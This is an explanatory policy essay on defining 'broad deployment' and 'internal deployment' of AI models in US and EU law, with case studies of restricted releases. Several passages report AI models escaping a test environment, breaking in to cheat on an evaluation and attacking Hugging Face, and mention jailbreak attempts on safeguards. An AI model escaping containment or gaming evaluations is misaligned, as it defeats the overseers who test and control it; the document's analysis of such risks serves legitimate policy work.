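# Defining "broad deployment" of AI systems for regulation

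## What "broad deployment" can mean

Deploying an AI model means, roughly, putting it to use or letting other people use it. Broad deployment is deployment on a scale that some rule treats as different in kind from limited use. The definition matters because laws, bills and company policies attach duties to the moment when a developer releases a model or widens access to it, and some proposals would require the developer to pause at that point. Whoever enforces such a rule must be able to tell whether that point has been reached. A model that only its developer has used is clearly not in broad deployment, and one that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week clearly is. Between these extremes, the answer depends on what one counts.

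### From the developer to the user

A model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is the trained program itself. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and an architecture that determines how the computer combines them. A system, such as ChatGPT, is what people use, and it consists of one or more models plus an interface and other software such as filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws roughly the same distinction, after reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screening 896 academic papers. It collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and found that the boundary between the two was often unclear.

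The confusion has practical effects. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The ban applied to the service, and OpenAI got it lifted by adding disclosures, though the data may well have stayed embedded in the model. Measuring breadth raises a similar problem. A system can have a huge number of users while one of its models handles little of the traffic, and one model can be part of thousands of systems, none of them widely used.

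The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model, can make it available in several ways, often at once. It can build its own product. It can sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers; the people using that software may never learn which model it uses. Cloud companies also resell access. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of Amazon Bedrock, through which customers reach Anthropic's Claude. Amazon is then a provider of Claude, meaning that it makes the model available, but not its developer. The developer can also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Business,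 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, associates publishing weights with "uncontrolled harms".

A developer can count the registered users of its own app. If it offers the model through an API, it sees only its customers, any one of which might run an app with a million users. Once people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer knows almost nothing about the model's use.

### What a threshold does

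Regulators usually make a vague notion like breadth enforceable by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision. A threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on something that varies smoothly, since the risk of a bank failure does not jump at $250 billion, and the quantity it uses is normally a proxy for what the regulator cares about.

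For advanced AI, the usual quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A developer can estimate this number when budgeting, before training starts, so it knows early which duties will apply.

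Training compute is fixed when training ends, before any customer uses the model. A model installed on every phone in Europe has the same training compute as an identical copy that nobody uses. Bommasani and colleagues list among the measure's known defects that it doesn't account for how models are distributed and adopted. Their examples range from Google's Gopher, which stayed fully closed, to Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download.

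Use can be measured only after deployment. Suppose a law requires certain tests before broad deployment and defines "broad" as ten million users. The developer can't be certain that it had to run the tests until ten million people already have the model. The law could instead rely on forecasts, or allow developers to widen access in stages and count users at each one, but either rule would be more complicated than a compute threshold.

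### Four things "broad" may describe

"Broad deployment" may refer to who is allowed to use the model. The developer can open access to a few chosen partners, to paying subscribers, or to anyone who accepts the terms. Because the developer decides this in advance, it is the easiest of the four notions to write into a rule.

They may instead mean how many people actually use it. Röttger and colleagues call this "reach" and define it as the number of people who directly interact with a given model, which excludes someone who only reads an article the model wrote.

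"Broad deployment" may also refer to how much work a model does, measured in requests answered or tasks completed. The amount of work used to follow the number of users fairly closely, but it no longer has to, because one person can start a thousand agents, each a running copy of a model that carries out a long task with little supervision.

Finally, "broad" may describe how much depends on the model, meaning what would stop or go wrong if it failed. Röttger and colleagues mention this sense, with infrastructure, healthcare and finance as examples, but put it outside the scope of their study. Bommasani and colleagues include it when they write of models with "broad dependence". They add that a model's impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, and is greater when, for example, the model helps decide who gets a job or a home.

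How widely a model is available can differ greatly from how many people it affects. In an invented example, Model A is open to anyone with a payment card but has never had many users. Model B is for sale only to 50 banks, but it may affect far more people because the banks use it to screen card payments for fraud.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may use it | anyone who pays | 50 banks |
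| People using it in a month | 20,000 | 1,500 bank staff |
| Requests in a month | 400,000 | 900 million |
| What stops if it fails | very little | card payments at 50 banks |

A rule based on access or people would cover A but not B, while one based on work or dependence would cover only B.

The measures in different rows also don't reliably rise and fall together. If the banks used B only for one nightly check that they needed in order to open the next morning, its requests would fall from 900 million a month to about 1,500, but the banks would depend on it just as much. A model that a government reserves for its 300,000 civil servants has narrower access than A but fifteen times as many users.

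### Harms that need wide use and harms that do not

Which of these meanings a regulator should care about depends on the harm. Röttger and colleagues base their argument on harms that require wide use. A chat assistant influences what its users read about a subject and how they see it. A slight political slant, a gender stereotype in a story, or an American assumption about manners has almost no effect in a single conversation.

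As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's slant on some topic changes one person's mind in every 10,000 conversations about it. If the model has 5,000 such conversations a month, it will change one mind every two months, and nobody will notice. At 200 million a month, it will change 20,000 minds a month, all in the same direction. This can happen even if the model is not especially capable and its users intend no harm.

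Röttger and colleagues concede that wide use alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but they think harms of this kind are "almost certainly materialising right now". They infer this from how many people already use these models rather than from measurements of people's opinions, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

Other harms depend on what a model can do, and one capable person misusing it is enough to cause them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said that its hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release generally. Selected firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, joined an effort to repair the security flaws Mythos had found. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, notes that some people doubted the danger but that these firms and the US government took it seriously. Measured by number of users, the deployment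 was tiny, but if Anthropic was right, it was tiny because the model was dangerous, so its size was not evidence that the model was safe.

The number of users stops being informative very early. Assume that each user has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being both willing and able to do serious damage. With 50 users, the chance that at least one such person has access is 0.05%. With 100,000 users it is 63%, and with a million it is above 99.99%. Growing to 100 million users adds more attackers but barely changes the chance that there is at least one. A threshold in the tens of millions, such as EU law sets for large online platforms, would therefore come far too late for this kind of harm. Who the users are matters more, since 50 banks that a developer has vetted pose a different risk from 50 anonymous accounts.

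AI systems can cause harm even when no one misuses them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to NDTV Profit's *New AI Models, Critical Threshold, And A Design Debate*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that OpenAI acknowledged two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken in to cheat on an evaluation. No customer use was involved. The same article quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice concludes that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses as well as public releases.

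Model B does not quite fit this division. If it began to reject legitimate payments, the damage would be large even though the model has few users and none of them means any harm. It seems best to treat this as a harm from wide use, where use is measured by the number of payments rather than the number of users.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to fit the purpose of the rule. Here that would mean testing for dangerous capabilities where the worry is misuse, and measuring impact where the worry is disruption from mass adoption. The EU AI Act addresses both, and one of its recitals states that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". In practice, capability has had most of the attention. Röttger and colleagues found that all four risks singled out in the third draft of the Act's code of practice were capability risks.

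### The phrase in company statements and in law

Companies and journalists use "broad" and related words loosely, and in more than one of the four senses. OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, from February 2025, mentions extra testing before "broadening the release" of a research tool that had first gone to subscribers on its Pro plan. "Broadening" here refers to access, with no number given. A heading on OpenAI's *Research and releases* page reads "Broad access through consistent standards", and the text under it concerns the various services that offer OpenAI's models, so "broad" there seems to refer to the number of outlets. NDTV Profit writes that the strongest hacking features of OpenAI's Astra model will go to vetted users first, with "wider defensive use" through a special programme, so even the wider group has to go through a programme to get access.

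No law appears to define "broad deployment", though one might, since US state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, according to Bommasani and colleagues. The laws do define "deploy", but without reference to scale. Under the California act, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, deploying a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so one customer is enough. The definition excludes cases where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The July 2026 text of a federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has nearly the same wording, though its sponsor has since revised the bill.

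Even "deploy" has no single legal meaning. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* quotes the Colorado law on high-risk AI, in which "deploys" means "to use" such a system. Under that definition, the deployer is the bank that uses the software to screen loan applicants, not the company that supplied it.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has a section headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" but does not define "deployment" or "broad deployment." The order uses a classified test of hacking ability to determine which models it covers. It sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to those models up to 30 days before they give access to "other trusted partners."

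The EU AI Act comes closest to defining breadth with a number. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. Model B, with its 50 banks, would fall far below that threshold.

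## Deployment as a legal event, and use inside the developer

American laws on frontier AI impose duties when a developer gives an outsider access to a model, while the EU AI Act imposes them when the model is first supplied on the European market. A single customer can be enough in either case.

California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027, though the National Law Review reports that many of its duties begin only in 2028.

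The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is being revised. Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of the new version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text was still not out ten days later. The July text therefore remains the guide to what "deploy" would mean. The July version would have barred states from adding certain obligations of their own, but the revision would let more protective state laws survive, so the states' definitions would still matter if Congress passed the revised bill.

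### The American formula

Under California's act and the July bill, a model is deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software, unless the "primary purpose" of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. The version before the U.S. House of Representatives also requires this to happen "in interstate or foreign commerce", the usual ground on which Congress regulates business. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill groups the New York and Illinois acts with California's as closely related statutes. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's. Illinois requires a public report before or at deployment.

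A developer makes a model available when it gives an outsider the means to use it, whether or not it charges for access. If a customer receives an access key on Monday and sends a first request on Friday, the natural reading is that the developer deployed the model on Monday.

Neither text defines "third party". The term covers customers but not employees, and it is unclear whether it covers a developer's affiliates. Both texts add affiliates' revenue to the developer's own when deciding whether it counts as large, but they leave open whether an affiliate is a third party. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' use of AlphaFold, a protein-structure model, as an example of internal deployment. The two are separate companies with the same parent, so if they shared a frontier model in this way, a court might have to decide whether one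 had deployed it to the other.

The four listed purposes cover the usual ways of distributing a model. An API customer uses it, someone who downloads the weights copies it, and an app maker combines it with other software. They don't cover the sale of what a model produces. A developer could keep its best model internal, use it to design drugs or write software, and sell the results without deploying the model. Whether the developer has avoided deployment is less clear when customers choose the input. If a customer emails a question, an employee types it into the model and the customer gets the answer the next day, the service is hard to distinguish from a chatbot with delayed replies.

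Under this definition, the fraud-screening model from the earlier example counts as deployed once the first of its 50 banks has access. The July bill would then require the developer to publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer of a chat assistant that opens to a whole country would have to publish the same kind of report. An advantage of this early trigger is that the developer has to report by the time the first customer gets access. But growth from one customer to a hundred million doesn't trigger anything further.

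Two provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives text come close to distinguishing deployments by size. One lets a developer delay publishing the report if it deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer may wait until it first deploys the model without those obligations, but it must still send the report to the Commerce Department before or at the time of the confidential deployment. The number of users doesn't affect eligibility, so a secret deployment to 100,000 soldiers would qualify for the delay.

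The other provision requires a new report when the developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are a new fine-tuning capability (which lets customers train the model further), the release of weights, and a new feature. Opening a model to the public after 50 vetted partners have used it for six months looks like a significant change in how it is deployed, but none of the examples concerns who the users are or how many there are. The official in charge would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria, which could include wider access.

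### Three tests of the exception

Developers need outsiders to test models before customers get them, and the exception for development and evaluation allows this. It doesn't limit the number of testers or the length of the test. Whether the exception applies depends on the primary purpose, but neither text specifies whether that means the developer's purpose or the tester's.

The exception clearly applies when a developer hires a security firm to red-team a new model for six weeks by trying to get it to help with cyberattacks, because both sides want to find out what the model will do. It probably still applies if the firm learns something useful for its other work, since evaluation need only be the primary purpose. It no longer applies if the firm keeps its access for a year after handing in its report and uses the model on its own clients' networks.

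A beta test with 1,000 people could fall under the exception or outside it, depending on why they use the model rather than how many of them there are. In one version, the testers work through set tasks, report failures and lose access after a month, and the developer retrains the model on the results. In another, 1,000 accountants use the model for their daily work while the developer records error rates. The developer learns from both, but the accountants are using the model to get their own work done.

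Developers could also deploy a model without realizing it, because the wording exempts only evaluation of the model. If the model is finished and the beta tests whether people like a new app, the developer is evaluating the system. On a strict reading, the developer has then deployed the model.

The exception could do the most damage if it covered free research previews. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as one in November 2022 and asked users for feedback. If collecting feedback were enough to qualify, any developer could release a model to the public and call it an evaluation, because every large service produces data that its developer can learn from. A court would probably reject this argument for a product that most people use to write emails. Still, "primary purpose" depends on the developer's intention, and the developer writes most of the documents that record it. A regulator would need observable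 evidence, such as whether testers had assigned tasks and whether their access had an end date. A cap on the number of testers or days of testing would settle many of these disputes, but neither definition contains one.

### "Placing on the market" in Europe

In the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act calls the release event "placing on the market" and defines it as "the first making available" of a system or general-purpose model on the Union market. Making available means supplying the system or model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A developer therefore places a model on the market once, and continues to make it available for as long as the supply lasts.

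For systems, the Act defines another event, "putting into service", which means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "provider", which covers anyone who makes a model available to others.

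A free research preview would count as placing on the market if it took place in the course of a commercial activity. The Act has its own exception for testing, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work, which is stricter than the American "primary". The beta test with the accountants might count as evaluation in California if a court looked only at the developer's purpose, but it would be unlikely to qualify under the recital.

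The commercial element can also make the European term narrower. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, as Pistillo quotes it, non-profit organisations are assessed case by case, on factors such as how regularly they supply the product. A charity that gave a frontier model to one hospital on one occasion would have deployed it under California's definition but might not have placed it on the market under the EU's.

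### Use inside the developer

Under California's act, a developer could give 5,000 employees access to a model and start 100,000 agents without deploying it, because employees are not third parties. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also lists "use" and "deployment" separately, which suggests that a model can be used without being deployed.

Researchers have nevertheless settled on the phrase "internal deployment". Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", a 2025 definition that Pistillo adapts. Acharya and Delaney, whom Pistillo also quotes, allow for a few outside experts given access by the company, so their definition overlaps with the American exception for evaluation.

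Internal use can last for months and have large effects. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, improved the efficiency of Google's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of the Gemini models it uses. Pistillo reports a common view among AI researchers that developers often choose their most capable models for internal use. A law that applies only once a third party gets access to a model therefore tends to apply later to the strongest models, and may never apply to some of them.

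The research focuses mainly on one use, the automation of AI research. The worry is that models that help design and train their successors could speed up progress so much that people can no longer understand or check the result. In the strong form of this scenario, all the important steps happen before any customer has access. Its likelihood is disputed, but the legal point doesn't depend on it. If a model with a hidden flaw helps build the next five models, its effects reach the public even though the developer never released it.

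The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave lawmakers an example of harm from an unreleased model. It prompted Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack involved an unreleased model and began in a test, so the bill would seem not to cover it.

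### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined the arguments on both sides and found it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, though he leans towards thinking it does. His case is good for AI systems, because the Act applies to providers that put a system into service, and it defines that phrase to include supply for the provider's own use in the Union. A developer that gives its Paris office an internal coding agent seems to fit this definition exactly.

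Pistillo finds other ways the Act could apply to internal use. The Act applies to deployers located in the Union, which could include the European staff of an American developer. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere when people use their system's output in the Union. The Act might cover a research system that ran only in California if a colleague in Dublin worked with its results.

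General-purpose models are a harder case, because the Act applies to their providers only once they place the model on the market. One could stretch that phrase to cover a developer's internal use of its model by borrowing from another EU regulation, which defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading fits poorly with the natural meaning of the words and would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

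His better argument relies on Recital 97, which treats a provider's model as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act would then cover nearly every model in serious internal use, because a model can't write code or run experiments until its developer builds it into a system.

This relies heavily on a recital, which can help interpret a law's articles but can't override them. Pistillo himself invokes that limit against a different recital that would widen the research exemption. Another sentence in Recital 97, which he quotes only in a footnote, partly supports the opposite view. Under it, the obligations for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

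That sentence looks like the drafters' most direct statement on internal use, and it suggests a test based on what the model does. A model that summarises meeting notes would be exempt, but one that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. The status of a model that writes the training code for the next commercial model would depend on whether that work is essential to the later product, which becomes clearer as the developer's engineers do less of it themselves. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give some support to covering internal use, since their examples of placing on the market include a model "used for internal processes".

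The Act also exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. If automating AI research counted as scientific research, the use that worries researchers most would be exempt. Pistillo argues that it usually doesn't count, because another recital treats "product-oriented" research separately. To distinguish the two, he uses the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be scientific, while a model that improves the developer's training methods would be product-oriented.

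Pistillo admits that the analogy is limited. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific and enormous, so scale can't be decisive. Purpose is also unreliable, because a method discovered out of curiosity may be used in a product the next year.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but the exemption no longer applies once the developer's staff start using the result. The uncertainty about internal use matters less for models that eventually reach the market, because the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk throughout the model's life, including before release. It matters most for models that the developer will only use internally or has not yet decided whether to release.

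### Duties that do not wait for deployment

American legislators have mostly left the definition of "deploy" alone and added separate duties for internal use. California's act, as Pistillo quotes it, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. According to the National Law Review, Illinois takes the same approach and also requires large developers to register if they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. A developer that runs a model only for its own staff still operates it, so the registration duty covers internal use too.

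Some federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before "internal or external deployment". Under California's definition of deployment, "internal deployment" would be a contradiction.

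| Text | Standing in early December 2026 | Duties for internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | in force | large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Illinois, SB 315 | signed, effective January 2027 | registration from 2027; a published safety framework covering internal use from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | bill, under revision | registration; internal use in the safety framework; regular risk summaries to the Commerce Department |
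| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | government testing before internal deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | bill | none for models kept inside, since it covers only systems offered to third parties |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives would require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to deploy a model and, separately, whether to use it internally. The developer would also have to submit a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months, unless it agreed another schedule with the regulator. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation, whose assessments would also cover internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the government's emergency orders could apply to internal use too.

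Incident reporting matters as much as any of this, because it doesn't depend on deployment. The California and Illinois laws treat "loss of control" of a frontier model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July federal bill drops that condition. If an unreleased model escaped a test environment and broke into another company without hurting anyone, the federal bill would probably require a report within 72 hours. The state laws would require one only if the event met another of their criteria, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows much greater catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face attack, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to go beyond reporting and pushed for new language on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

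OpenAI has adopted a finer division. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before it moves from staff use to release. No law requires these stages, and OpenAI can change them. But they mark when internal use begins, which the phrase "internal use" leaves open. Researchers have to run a model to train and test it, so a rule that started with the first run would apply before anyone knew what the model could do. OpenAI's first review comes later, when other staff are about to get the model, so it would not by itself stop an accident during testing.

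### Should internal use count?

One reason to regulate internal use is that a model can cause harm without being released to customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Secrecy makes this worse, because thousands of outsiders soon begin to find a released model's faults, while an internal model's faults are known only to people whose employer wants to keep using it. If release brings costly duties and internal use brings none, a developer also has a reason to keep its strongest model internal and sell only the results.

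On the other side, employees are a small group, and the developer can identify each of them, record what they do and cut off their access within minutes. None of this is possible once strangers have the weights. Safety research would suffer if every experiment needed approval, especially since some of it requires deliberately building models that misbehave. Reports on unreleased models would also be a tempting target for spies. The regulator would have no product launch to watch for, so it would depend largely on what developers chose to tell it.

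The point about small groups is weaker now that a few hundred employees can direct a very large number of agents, which carry out the actions themselves. Enforcement is difficult, but that is a stronger objection to requiring permission than to requiring reports. A regulator can check reports against computing logs and what employees tell it. Illinois protects employees who report serious risks, and Tam describes Connecticut's law as focused on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risk. These protections matter more for internal use than for release, because employees may be the only witnesses.

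A legislator could use the existing exception to define an internal counterpart to "deploy". Internal deployment would mean use by the developer's own staff or agents for any primary purpose other than developing or evaluating that same model. Red-teaming and test runs would remain exempt from the duty, while legal work, customer support and ordinary programming would trigger it. Using the model to build its successor would also trigger the duty, since the successor is a different model.

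The definition would have a gap if a developer kept retraining a single model, with the model's own help, and never gave the result a new name. The developer could describe all of that work as developing the model, and the definition would then exempt the activity that researchers studying internal deployment warn about most. To close this gap, the law would have to treat a large enough change as a new model. The July bill leaves much the same problem to its regulator under the heading of substantial modification.

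## Limited release and general release

Under California's law, a developer has deployed a model once the first outside customer can use it, even if almost no one else can. Weeks or months may pass before everyone who wants the model can use it, and the developer may give several groups access in the meantime. A rule about broad deployment has to pick one of these moments or count users instead.

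### The steps between no access and general release

Companies use "preview", "early access" and "trusted access" loosely, so it is more useful to look at what keeps other people out.

| Step | Who gets access | What keeps others out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named partners | organisations the developer picked | there is no way to apply |
| Vetted applicants | those who apply and pass a check | the check |
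| Business customers | companies that pay | not being a company, or the price |
| Waiting list | everyone who signs up, in turn | time |
| General release | anyone who accepts the terms and, where asked, pays | price, excluded countries, bans for misuse |

A developer can skip stages of release, or use several at once for different groups. A waiting list is closer to a slow general release than to vetting, because the developer decides only when a person gets access, not whether. This is true even if the list admits fewer people in its first week than a partner programme does. Selling only to businesses is harder to classify, because in some countries anyone can register a company in a day.

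Staged release became a subject of debate in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes between February and November to watch for misuse before publishing the largest. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on that release, arranged release options on a "gradient" of six levels from fully closed to fully open. Both efforts mainly concerned how much of a model outsiders receive, from use through a web page to the weights themselves. In the main cases of 2026, developers kept the weights private and varied who could use the model and for what.

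### GPT-5.6: about 20 companies, then everyone

In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to the US government for about a month. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability, meaning hacking skills comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted model.

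The launch followed on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a "limited preview" of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, through the API and the coding tool Codex. Only partners could use the models, including Luna, the cheapest. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that there were around 20 partner companies and that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

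Accounts of that approval differ. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it notified the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first, and that in practice OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. If the government never rejected a name, it is hard to tell whether it chose the users or only knew who they were.

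Some outsiders had used the model well before the preview. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* quotes one company's chief executive, who had been testing it "for months", and another who complained about the time after "we lost access". It isn't clear when the second executive lost access. If that happened when the preview began, the official launch left some people with less access than before. Under California's definition, this earlier testing was not deployment if its primary purpose was evaluation.

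During the preview, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 9 July OpenAI released all three models to the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration. Access was still uneven. In *GPT 5.6 release*, notes written at the time, the user ndurner listed Terra and Luna as available on free plans but could not yet find the new models on an EU account with OpenAI. The same user could reach them through OpenRouter, a reseller.

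GPT-5.6 therefore has at least two release dates. Under a law with California's definition, the model was deployed by 26 June, and the public launch 13 days later was not a new deployment. Under a rule that applies from general release, it was deployed on 9 July. OpenAI published a safety document with the preview but held back its expanded test results until the model became broadly available. If a rule had required full results at first deployment, OpenAI would have had to publish them 13 days before most people could use the model.

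### Did the government give permission?

Two days before the public launch, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. The official cited the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, which disclaims any mandatory licensing.

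Critics think the administration was in effect licensing models. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Conner makes a similar case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He cites a post in which Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. He also argues that OpenAI could hardly have ignored the export controls the Commerce Department had imposed on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier.

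The official was right that the order gave no one the power to forbid the launch. OpenAI may still not have felt free to refuse, and Conner's evidence suggests it had good reason not to refuse. But nobody knows what the administration would have done if OpenAI had gone ahead on 26 June.

If a definition called a release "limited" while the government must approve each user, and "general" once it lifts that condition, it would give no answer for GPT-5.6, because the government denies that it had any approval to give. An outsider could, however, establish that about 20 companies had access on one date and the public had it on another.

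### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Cisco, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic called this a "gated research preview", but the partners were using the model to secure their own software rather than to evaluate it. Anthropic also set a price of $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, though it offered up to $100 million in credits. By the "primary purpose" test in California's law, this looks like deployment from the first day.

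Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company began adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, bringing the total to roughly 200. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. The programme included few organisations, but a very large number of people depended on the code it worked on. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

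In the same announcement, Anthropic said that general release of such abilities would require safeguards that it had not yet developed and that, as far as it knew, nobody else had either. One week later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic's head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the main reason for the timing was greater confidence in those safeguards. Perhaps the decisive test results arrived during that week, but anyone who had planned around the first statement would have expected a much longer wait. A regulator that relied on such statements would have had seven days' notice.

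A developer can also go directly from selected partners to the public, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Anthropic had discussed a wider programme for vetted applicants, but general release came first.

### One deployment or two?

On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When they flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user is told. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic said Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in the rest.

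Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Three products with different permitted uses and users would then run on one model.

There is a good case for treating the two releases as one deployment. California's definition concerns the model, and both releases use the same one. The strength of the safeguards is also uncertain. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could break them, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anyone who found such a method could get something close to Mythos 5 while paying only for Fable 5.

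The case for counting two deployments is that, as long as the safeguards hold, the public can't use the abilities that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 counted as a general release of those abilities, safeguards would make no legal difference, and developers would have less reason to build them.

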